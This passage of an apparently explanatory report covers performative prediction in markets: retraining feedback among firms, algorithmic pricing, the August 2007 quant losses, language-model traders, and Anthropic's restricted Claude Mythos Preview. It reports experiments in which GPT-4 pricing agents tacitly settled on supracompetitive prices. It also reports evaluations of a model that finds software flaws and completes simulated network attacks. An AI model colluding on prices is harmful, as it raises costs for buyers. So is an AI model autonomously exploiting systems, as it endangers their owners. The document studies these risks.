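Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the convergence theorem to several firms that retrain together. Let εᵢ be the most that firm i's data can move per unit change in the combined list of all the firms' parameters, and let βᵢ and γᵢ be the smoothness and strong convexity of its loss. If each firm's loss depends only on its own model and its own data, retraining converges to a single stable set of models whenever

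√( Σ (βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)² ) < 1.

In the price example, raising all N forecasts by one unit changes the combined list by √N and the price by Na, so every εᵢ is a√N. For the squared loss, βᵢ and γᵢ are equal, so the left side of the condition is Na, the factor in the table. It is also Na when the influences have mixed signs, because the condition has to cover the worst combination of changes. Ten sellers whose influences have random signs therefore fail the condition when Na is 1.5, although their forecasts usually settle.

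Farina and Perdomo point out that the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of firms grows. Part of this is due only to the way the condition combines the firms' ratios. For example, if 45 sellers are in separate towns, each with a ratio of 0.15 and no influence on the others, retraining converges in every town. But the left side is 0.15 × √45, slightly more than 1, so the condition fails. A failure of the condition therefore means little until we know how much the firms affect each other's data.

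*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives statistical methods for checking such a system. They let several retraining firms calculate confidence intervals for their models, but the results for stable models assume the same kind of limit on the firms' combined influence, so an analyst has to establish that limit by other means first.

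Beyond the limit, the firms' behavior depends on how they learn. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several forecasters predicting the same outcome, where each forecast pushes the outcome away from itself. Each forecaster divides a fixed total weight among the available features and, rather than refitting completely, shifts some of that weight after every round at a speed set by its learning rate. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given set of influences, the forecasts converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough, subject to some technical conditions. They also prove that, for any given learning rate common to all forecasters, the forecasts can become chaotic once the total influence is large enough, even with only two features. Chaos here means that two runs from different starting forecasts can keep coming arbitrarily close to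 each other and separating again forever.

Their simulation has a stable point that puts 70 per cent of the weight on one feature. Linearising their equation around that point shows that forecasts near it return to it if

learning rate × (1 + total influence) < 0.476.

With a learning rate of 0.05 and an influence of 1 each, at most eight forecasters can stay within this limit. Halving the learning rate raises the maximum to eighteen. Piliouras and Yu find that both the forecasts and their errors become chaotic at a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14. A lower learning rate therefore helps, but how low it must be depends on the forecasters' combined influence, which no single forecaster can observe.

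Farina and Perdomo extend their stable mixtures to several firms without any limit on influence. If every firm uses a no-regret algorithm, the history of all their models, taken together, is approximately stable, meaning that no firm would have had a much lower average loss by using one fixed model throughout. This holds for any number of firms. A draw from the mixture picks one past round and gives every firm the model it used in that round. The mixture describes what happened in the market, but rivals could hardly use it as a pricing policy, since they would have to make the draw together.

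The guarantee also allows very bad outcomes. If the ten sellers in the earlier example can only forecast prices between 0 and 10, and each forecasts the average of all past prices, their forecasts rise to 10 and stay there, while the price is 16. These forecasts are stable because 10 is the permitted forecast closest to 16.

### High prices can be stable

Economists worry mainly that pricing software might lead prices to settle too high. This is a different problem from prices failing to settle, and reducing one can worsen the other.

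In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. Each seller's software uses past sales to estimate how many sales a higher price loses, but it leaves out the rival's price. If the two prices have varied independently, the software correctly estimates that raising the price by 1 loses two sales. Both sellers then settle on 3.33, the competitive price, at which neither could gain by changing its price alone.

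If the two programs have instead raised and lowered their prices together, each seller's increase lost two customers, but the other seller's increase sent one back. Each program therefore estimates that an increase loses only one sale, and both settle on 5, the price a monopolist owning both firms would charge. If the two prices vary equally and have correlation r, each program estimates a loss of 2 − r sales, and the price settles at 10/(3 − r).

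| Correlation of past prices, r | Factor by which retraining multiplies an error | Price | Sales per seller | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) describes how sellers' programs can raise prices when they experiment independently but their experiments end up correlated. As the correlation rises, buyers pay more and retraining settles faster. At the monopoly price the software is performatively stable, so a check of its predictions would find nothing wrong.

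Software can also keep prices high by responding directly to a rival's price cuts. In earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues, programs using Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method, learned to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raised their prices again over several periods. This response leaves little profit in cutting prices, so both programs avoid it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such high prices "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when nobody designed the software to produce them.

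### Petrol stations and rented flats

The best field evidence that joint adoption matters comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted. An earlier version, from 2020, estimated the increase at 28 per cent when both adopted and found no change when only one did, so a trial at one station in a pair would have shown no effect.

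In the 2020 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took this as a sign that the software had gradually learned not to compete. If so, a trial of only a few months would have missed the effect, even if it had included both stations.

The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Some of these changes may have had other causes, such as a new manager. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, so the study used adoption decisions across a station's brand to separate the software's effect from local conditions. This works only if those decisions affect a station's margins through the software alone, but a brand may introduce other changes at the same time.

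Software might also raise margins just by tracking demand better. The result for stations without competitors suggests this is not the whole explanation, because a local monopolist would also benefit from better information about demand.

Better tracking of demand matters more in rented housing. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), matched American property managers' adoption of pricing software with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Managers who used the software raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times, as expected if it helped them respond to the market. But rents and vacancy rates were higher in local markets where the software was more widely used. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that a model in which the software's users coordinated fitted the data better than one in which they set prices independently.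 That comparison depends on estimates of demand and costs, because nobody can directly observe the rents landlords would have charged if they had priced independently.

RealPage sells the best-known software of this kind. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued it, alleging that landlords gave it private lease data, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors. The Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage could still train its models on such data, but only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices,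 and accept a court-appointed monitor.

Of these terms, the requirement to use older data would slow the feedback but not weaken it. If the sellers in the price example trained on year-old prices, an error would still come back multiplied by Na, but a year later, so the limit would still lie between six and seven sellers. The geographical rule may weaken the feedback, because a rise in one city's rents would enter the model only as part of a state average. Removing the features that held rents up addresses the price level directly, whether or not retraining would have settled.

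The two field studies report higher margins and rents when many sellers use pricing software. They don't report that retraining fails to converge. Like the studies of AI Overviews, they measure a deployment shift, not sensitivity, but here the shift depends on how many competitors adopt the software.

### Language models as sellers

Older pricing algorithms such as Q-learning need long and costly training before a seller can use them, while a general-purpose language model needs only instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set the price of one product for 300 rounds. Each copy saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the previous 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.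 The copies could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One set repeated that the aim was profit, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the instructions that stressed only profit led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92 under the experiment's demand formula. Even with the reminder about undercutting, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about 15 per cent above the competitive level.

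This experiment comes closer to measuring sensitivity than the field studies do, because it compares two versions of a system in use rather than use with no use. A few sentences of instructions changed the price substantially. But the distance between two texts has no natural unit, so the result doesn't give a value for ε. GPT-4's parameters also stayed fixed, and the feedback ran through the price history and the notes, as it does through live traffic data in a navigation app. The convergence theorem does not cover this kind of feedback.

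To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the sellers' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because these mentions were so rare, they might not have affected prices, so the researchers tested their effect. They returned runs to an earlier round, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the seller set the next price. The seller chose a substantially higher price than before, so such notes influence prices, although they may not be the main cause of the high prices.

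When one seller had the profit instructions and the other the undercutting instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the seller with the profit instructions charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so changing one seller's instructions again gives a poor estimate of what happens when both change. The undercutting seller earned more than its rival, so a real firm would have some reason to choose different instructions from its competitor's. That would pull prices down, though not necessarily to the competitive level.

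The August 2026 version of the paper adds tests run with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Prices were again above the competitive level, so greater capability had not removed the effect. In a related experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided the goods among themselves.

These markets are artificial, but some firms already use such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. They also quote Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, as saying in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

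### Models from different vendors

Sellers might avoid acting as copies of each other by buying from different vendors, but only to the extent that the vendors' models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This restriction matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

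| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, run by Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. If the relation between accuracy and shared errors still holds for the much more capable models of 2026, buying from different vendors now offers less variety than it did. The study can't confirm this because it covers only models available by early 2025.

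A simulated labour market illustrates how such agreement can affect a group of firms. Twenty employers each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the employers had ranked them at random and independently. The twenty employers left out about as many people as five or six independent ones would have. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure may reflect justified agreement as well as shared error.

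None of these percentages can be used as the correlation r in the price examples. Two models may make the same mistakes in a quiz and still react differently to a rival's price cut, particularly if their owners give them different instructions. Products from different vendors can also become alike by learning from the same market. In the example with ten sellers, the forecasts agree after one retraining however far apart they start, because all the sellers see the same price. Different products reduce the combined feedback only if they keep responding to the market differently.

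A direct test would put models from several vendors in one market and change them first one at a time, then all together. Fish and colleagues' experiment with unequal sellers comes close, but it changed only the instructions, and both sellers used GPT-4.

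## Trading on the same signals

In the first half of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5 and 30 per cent. They were quantitative funds, which choose their trades with statistical models. Most of the losses came within three days, and prices recovered much of the way on the fourth. With long price records and staff trained to analyse them, these funds were well placed to learn how strongly a market responds to the people forecasting it, if past data could show it.

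### August 2007

Most of the funds that suffered worst were market-neutral. Such a fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly, borrowing and selling them now and buying them back later. When the whole market rises or falls, gains on one half about offset losses on the other. On 7 and 8 August the main American share index rose, yet these funds lost heavily.

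Khandani and Lo (2007) argue in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that the funds held many of the same shares because they had searched the same price histories with similar methods and found the same patterns, for example that shares with low prices relative to earnings tend to do well, or that last month's losers tend to recover. Many also used the same few commercial programs to measure risk and build portfolios.

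Hedge funds don't publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on about 3,700 American shares. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. In the table, for every $100 of shares bought and $100 sold short, the fund in the middle column has $100 of capital and the fund in the last column has $25.

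| Date in August 2007 | Return with $100 of capital | Return with $25 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum for the week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

Without the extra borrowing, the standard deviation of the strategy's daily return in 2006 was only 0.52 per cent. The last column is probably closer to what real funds experienced, because the strategy's average return had fallen from 0.57 per cent a day in 1998 to 0.15 per cent in 2006, and a fund would have had to borrow about as much as that column assumes to keep earning what it had earned in 1998. Such a fund would have lost a little over a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening. If it had kept all its positions, it would have ended the week only slightly down, but a fund that cut them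 on Wednesday or Thursday missed part of Friday's recovery.

Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to a chain of sales. A large fund or bank trading desk closed a market-neutral portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because lenders were demanding more collateral for its mortgage investments. It sold the shares it owned, which pushed their prices down, and bought back the shares it had sold short, which pushed theirs up. Every fund with similar positions lost money on both its long and short positions. Some then reached their own borrowing or risk limits and closed positions too, which caused further losses. When the selling stopped, prices moved back.

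The chain doesn't require anyone's forecasts to be wrong. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. The numbers predict nothing, but if one fund closes its positions quickly, the others still lose money.

Several details fit this explanation. Friday's rebound would be odd if the shares' underlying value had changed. The losses were largest among small to medium-sized companies, whose shares are profitable enough for such funds and still easy enough to trade. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, even though a Russian default caused huge losses at funds trading bonds. By 2007, funds had much more money in such share strategies and were borrowing more to trade them.

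But the evidence is all indirect. The price pattern makes coordinated selling a good explanation, but without trading records from the funds, the researchers can't identify the first seller or tell whether the first sale was forced or a voluntary reduction in risk. In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the start more closely. Their simulations pointed to a gradual unwinding through July, a short burst from 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August, and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. The simulations also suggested a second cause. From 8 August, firms that normally take the other side of others' trades seem to have withdrawn capital, so each sale moved prices further. Khandani and Lo still called their hypotheses speculative, though the version they published in the *Journal of Financial Markets* in 2011 keeps both causes.

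A fund could have suffered the same losses that week without retraining its model, because price changes caused losses, losses led to sales, and those sales moved prices again. The feedback also had thresholds. A fund below its borrowing limit could ignore a small loss, but a slightly larger loss could force it to sell a large part of its portfolio. The effects of a small disturbance in a normal month would therefore have given little warning of what happened in August.

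### What past prices cannot reveal

Khandani and Lo point out that a risk estimate based only on the historical record can't reflect an extreme event that the record doesn't contain. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) shows that even an unlimited record of ordinary days may contain no information about how a market will respond to a model.

The proof uses one line:

Y = μ(H) + bA + e.

H is what the forecaster knows today, Y is tomorrow's price change, and A is the trade that the forecast leads to. The change that would have happened without this trade is μ(H), and e is noise that averages zero. The feedback coefficient b is the effect of one unit of trading on the price change. (Schmitt writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the smoothness β in the stability ratio.)

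When a fund tests a model on old prices, it isn't trading on the forecasts, so A and bA are both zero. Every value of b therefore fits the record equally well, however many years the record covers. Suppose μ(H) = H, H has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the fund forecasts H and, in use, trades A = H. Its average squared error is 0.25 in the test and 0.25 + b² in use, which is 0.25 if b is 0, 0.5 if b is −0.5 and 1.25 if b is −1.

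Real price records contain the trades of other funds, some of which used similar signals. If those funds always traded the same way on the same signal, the record shows only the combined effect of the signal and their trading. Predicting what would happen if twice as much money followed the signal requires knowing each effect separately.

Changes in adoption over time are more informative, but other things change too. The average return on Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy fell from 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, while the assets of the relevant hedge funds grew to more than $160 billion. Crowding may explain part of this decline, but Khandani and Lo think that finer price steps on stock exchanges, better trading technology and less volatile share prices also contributed, so the decline alone doesn't show how much crowding caused.

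Schmitt's argument allows that tests on old data can still be useful. If an analyst knows from some other source the most that prices can move per unit of trading, multiplying this by the average trade size gives a limit on the deployment shift, and so on the gap between the loss in the test and the loss in use. This limit depends on how much money moves, not on how complex the model is. A test on old data may therefore be accurate for a complex model that controls little capital, but misleading for a strategy as simple as Khandani and Lo's, which needs only subtraction and division, if that strategy controls a lot of capital.

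### When the better forecaster does worse

Suppose a signal suggests that a share will rise by 1 per cent tomorrow. If many funds buy it today, much of the rise happens today and less is left for tomorrow. Schmitt represents this crowding by

Y = H − gA + e, with A = mcH.

Here the model forecasts cH, so c is the fraction of the signal that it passes on. The adoption m scales the trades, and g measures how strongly trading works against the signal. (Schmitt's letter for g is γ, which here has nothing to do with convexity.) In a test on old data, the average squared error is (1 − c)² plus the variance of the noise. In use it is

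(1 − c(1 + gm))² plus the variance of the noise.

The table compares a model that forecasts the full signal with one that forecasts a quarter of it, using Schmitt's values of 1.35 for g and 0.25 for the noise. It shows each model's error on the prices that result from its own use.

| Adoption, m | gm | Error when forecasting the full signal | Error when forecasting a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
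| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.35 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The full-signal model is the best possible forecaster in the test on old prices. Once gm exceeds 0.6, at an adoption of about 0.44, it does worse than the model that uses only a quarter of its information. Above that level of adoption, a fund that relied on the test to choose between the two would choose the worse model.

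If the rival model forecasts a fraction c of the signal, the order reverses when gm exceeds (1 − c)/(1 + c). For a rival that forecasts nine tenths of the signal, that threshold is about 0.05, which corresponds to only 4 per cent adoption. The differences in error are tiny at that level, but differences that small often determine how models rank by past accuracy.

Schmitt's paper doesn't deal with retraining, but we can work out what it would do in this model. While the funds use a model that forecasts cH, prices follow (1 − gmc)H plus noise. The best fit to those prices is therefore

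c_new = 1 − gm·c.

The stable value is 1/(1 + gm), and each round of retraining multiplies the deviation from it by −gm. Retraining converges only if gm is below 1, so gm corresponds to ρ in the convergence theorem. When g is 1.35, adoption must be below about 0.74 for retraining to converge.

So accuracy fails at a lower level of adoption than stability does. When adoption is between 0.44 and 0.74, the model that won the test does worse than the cautious one, but retraining would still converge, and the only remaining error would be noise. At gm = 0.6, for example, successive values of c are 1, 0.4, 0.76 and 0.54, approaching 0.625. A fund is in danger in this range if it trusts its old test and doesn't retrain.

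When gm reaches 1, retraining stops converging and alternates between forecasting the full signal and forecasting nothing. At that point the original model, which won the test, has an error of 1.25, the same as always forecasting no change, so it has lost all its value. At higher adoption the funds could still reach the stable forecast by moving only halfway towards the retrained forecast each time, as the operator of the traffic app could, because the feedback is self-negating here too.

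These thresholds come from an invented value of g, and Schmitt says the illustration is not evidence about any real asset. Schmitt cites August 2007 as the best-known real case of similar strategies failing together. The model fits that episode only loosely, because its traders respond smoothly to a forecast and never face a borrowing limit. It better fits another pattern Schmitt mentions, which is that published trading signals tend to lose their predictive power once they are widely known.

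### Randomized trades

A fund can learn b by randomizing part of its trading. If it randomly buys more or less on the same signal, its trades cause the average difference in later price moves. Google's routing trial and the browser experiments on search results worked on the same principle. Schmitt proves that ordinary regression then recovers b, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

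The proof assumes that the price change depends linearly on the signal and the trade, with coefficients that stay fixed throughout the trial. Some variation in the trades must be unexplained by the past and come from chance or an outside cause unrelated to the price. The signal and the trades must stay within fixed limits and vary separately enough for the regression to distinguish their effects. The noise must average zero whatever has happened before, have constant variance and rarely take extreme values. The assumption that extreme values are rare is doubtful in a crisis. On 10 August 2007, for example, the simulated strategy gained more than eleven times its usual daily standard deviation.

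A cautious fund will want to keep the random part of its trades small, but smaller random trades require more data to estimate b. With the noise in the example above, random trades of plus or minus 0.1 would require about 2,500 observations to estimate b with a standard error of 0.1. Trades of plus or minus 0.01 would require about 250,000 for the same standard error.

Even a precise estimate from small trades may be wrong for large ones. Studies of share trading find that price changes grow roughly with the square root of trade size, so a trade 100 times as large moves the price about 10 times as far. A fund that measured the effect at a hundredth of full size and scaled it up in proportion would overestimate the full effect tenfold. If the square-root rule held for arbitrarily small trades, the price response per unit traded would grow without limit near zero, and no finite sensitivity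 ε would cover models that trade almost nothing, even though their trades would hardly move prices.

Other errors lead to underestimates. A trial too small to push any fund to its borrowing limit doesn't measure the selling that follows when funds reach it. A fund that varies only its own trades also misses what happens when its rivals change theirs too, as in the petrol station example. And b can change with conditions. If Khandani and Lo are right that trading firms withdrew capital from 8 August, an estimate made in June would have understated how far each sale moved prices that week. Schmitt claims only to estimate effects over a short horizon, and recommends reporting how a model performs at different levels of adoption. Performance at high levels usually has to be simulated.

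### Do AI traders follow one another?

Several research groups have tested language models in artificial markets, where every trader can be a model. The first question is whether these models copy one another as people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private hint about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little and can see what earlier traders did. Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four models (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of Meta's Llama and one of Amazon's Nova) and averaged the results.

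The language models followed their private hint in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. In a cascade, traders disregard their own hint because of what others have done. Cascades accounted for only 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. When the models did disregard their hint, they tended to trade against the crowd.

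Hansen and Lee then varied the instructions. Copying others can be sensible because earlier trades contain information, but the models at first made too little use of it. With added guidance on maximizing profit, they disregarded their own hint when doing so was profitable, but still tended not to follow the crowd. When the hints used red for a probably valuable asset and green for a probably poor one, the models made very few sensible decisions, even though the instructions explained the colours. A bank that tested its trading system with one set of labels might therefore get quite different behaviour with another.

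This is evidence against one common worry, but it concerns copying, and traders can act alike without copying each other. Suppose 100 traders each follow a separate hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. When the asset is valuable, about 70 of them buy and 30 sell. If all 100 instead follow the same news item, which is right equally often, they either all buy or all sell. No trader copies another in either case. The quantitative funds of 2007 were in roughly the second position, since each followed its own analysis of data that they all had. Hansen and Lee leave the effects of many firms using the same model to later research.

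Two other studies found less variation among language-model traders than among human ones. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a market that reliably produces bubbles among people, meaning prices far above what the asset's dividends justify. Most language models kept prices near the justified value, though a few, including GPT-3.5, produced mild bubbles. The models' final wealth also varied less than people's. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) let each model's decisions affect the price that the other models saw next. The models were imperfectly rational in much the way people are, but their behavior varied less.

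Models look less rational in newer experiments. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested fourteen models, usually in markets of 20 copies of the same one. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, and cash earned 5 per cent, so the share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout. The models expected recent price rises to continue, and they sold winning shares while holding on to losing ones, as human investors do. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than people, whose trades often depend surprisingly little on their stated expectations. In Schmitt's terms, the same change in forecast therefore produces a larger change in trading, which strengthens the feedback for a given price response per trade.

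Ouyang and Sui also changed the instructions. Prompts that discouraged particular biases made bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged those biases made bubbles larger. Like the pricing experiment with GPT-4, this compares two versions of a system in use. The result also suggests that one supplier's change to its standard instructions could shift many traders in the same direction on the same day. Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators use this effect by requiring stabilising prompts.

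### The same software and different decisions

Copies of one model do not always act together. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates investors in a fund deciding whether to withdraw their money early. Early withdrawals hurt those who stay, so each investor has more reason to leave if others are leaving. Everyone should stay if the fund's investments are very good and leave if they are very bad. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do, so it is self-consistent for everyone to stay or for everyone to leave.

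In this middle range, language models with identical prompts formed different beliefs about the others, so some left and some stayed. Investors using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, instead learned to all stay when the quality of the investment was above a certain threshold and all leave when it was below. A small fall in quality near that threshold would therefore cause a full run on the fund, and no finite ε allows such a jump.

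When Anand and colleagues added a small risk that the fund would default, the Q-learning investors withdrew too often, even from funds in good condition. Bad experiences taught them to withdraw, which left them few chances to learn that staying was usually profitable. The language models reasoned about average returns and were hardly affected. They became more predictable when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund, because the signals led them to similar expectations about the other investors.

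These results make it harder to judge the risk by counting how many firms use the same model. Identical language models disagreed, while separately trained Q-learning investors ran together. This is consistent with the finding that language models vary less than people, because the amount of disagreement depends on the problem. Capable models are likely to find the same answer when a task has one that is clearly best, but they may disagree when the answer depends on guessing what others will do. The experiments are small and stylised, and Hansen and Lee's models were old by late 2026.

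### Regulators' concern about common models

According to Hansen and Lee, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in a 2024 report that widespread use of AI could make firms' modelling approaches more alike and market movements more correlated. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann add that AI systems react fast and rely on common data, which could make the shift from calm to crisis more abrupt. Hansen and Lee also cite simulations by Dou and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning traders learned to coordinate their trades and earned more than they would have under competition.

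These are arguments about what could happen, supported by theory and simulation. Staff researchers wrote the two central-bank papers, which do not represent the views of the Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank. The papers also reach different conclusions. One finds that language models might reduce bubbles, while the other finds that the effect depends on how the AI learns and what information it receives.

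Showing that many firms traded the same way would not be enough to link an actual market fall to common AI models. In September 2025, Hansen and Lee wrote that the effects of generative AI on markets were yet to be seen, and that researchers have trouble distinguishing traders who copy one another from traders who happen to have the same information. Khandani and Lo used public records of trades to time a burst of selling in August 2007 to within minutes, but they could not say who sold or why. To attribute a fall to a shared model, an investigator would need to know which firms were using it, what recommendations they got from it, and what they would have done without it.

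## Claude Mythos Preview and the institutions of software security

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside organisations that received access at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Because the model has so few users, it can help test whether a sufficiently capable system can change institutions without being widely adopted.

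Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three cases that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a group of flaws in the core of Linux. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Anthropic can use the hash to prove later what it knew, without revealing the document's contents now.

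Anthropic limited the release because attackers could use the same skill. Before offering models of this kind widely, it wanted safeguards that block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these on a less capable model first. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, adds that the restriction was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

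### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

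The April tests used simulated networks with no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has access to the network. It remains unknown whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### A wider range of actions

Capability may threaten the small-sensitivity assumption because a capable system has more actions to choose from, so a small change in its parameters may lead to a very different action. It can also work on longer tasks, over which the effects of its actions accumulate. People and institutions then reorganise in response to the system, which changes the data again.

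The probabilities of a language model's actions vary smoothly with its parameters. Suppose a small change in the parameters makes one action more likely by 0.01 and another less likely by the same amount. If the Wasserstein-1 distance between the data distributions that result from the two actions is Δ, the overall data distribution moves by 0.01Δ. Δ is modest for a credit model that can only adjust an interest rate, but it can be very large for a model that may or may not find a flaw in an operating system.

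But a wide range of actions raises the sensitivity ε only if the probabilities of those actions also change noticeably with small changes in the parameters. If a developer could keep the probability of a harmful action near zero in every version, that action would contribute little to ε, however large its Δ.

Tasks with many steps can magnify small differences between versions. If every step of The Last Ones had the same independent chance of success, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts would require a 96.3 per cent chance at each step, and finishing in 6 of 10 would require 98.4 per cent. Raising the chance per step by about two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks. But real steps are not equally hard. At 96.3 per cent per step, the average attempt would get through about 18 steps before its first failure, whereas Mythos Preview averaged 22.

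The two results on The Last Ones are also weak evidence of a real improvement. If both versions had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The new success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely. Neither test measures ε, because a simulated network doesn't reorganise when a new model appears.

### Long horizons and performative reinforcement learning

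The convergence theorem for retraining concerns models that predict. An agent that acts over many steps is closer to the learner in reinforcement learning, which finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Perdomo and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning can be treated as a case of performative prediction. Retraining then means collecting data under one policy and finding the policy that would have done best in the situation those data describe.

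Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) developed this idea in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, fixed rules determine the reward for an action and its transition probabilities, which are the chances that it leads to each next state. In the performative version, both depend on the policy in use. A self-driving car, for example, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would get more reward in the environment that the first policy produces.

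An agent with discount factor q counts a reward t steps ahead as worth qᵗ times the same reward now. The papers write this factor as γ, which already stands for strong convexity here. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − q), which is 10 steps when q is 0.9 and 100 steps when q is 0.99.

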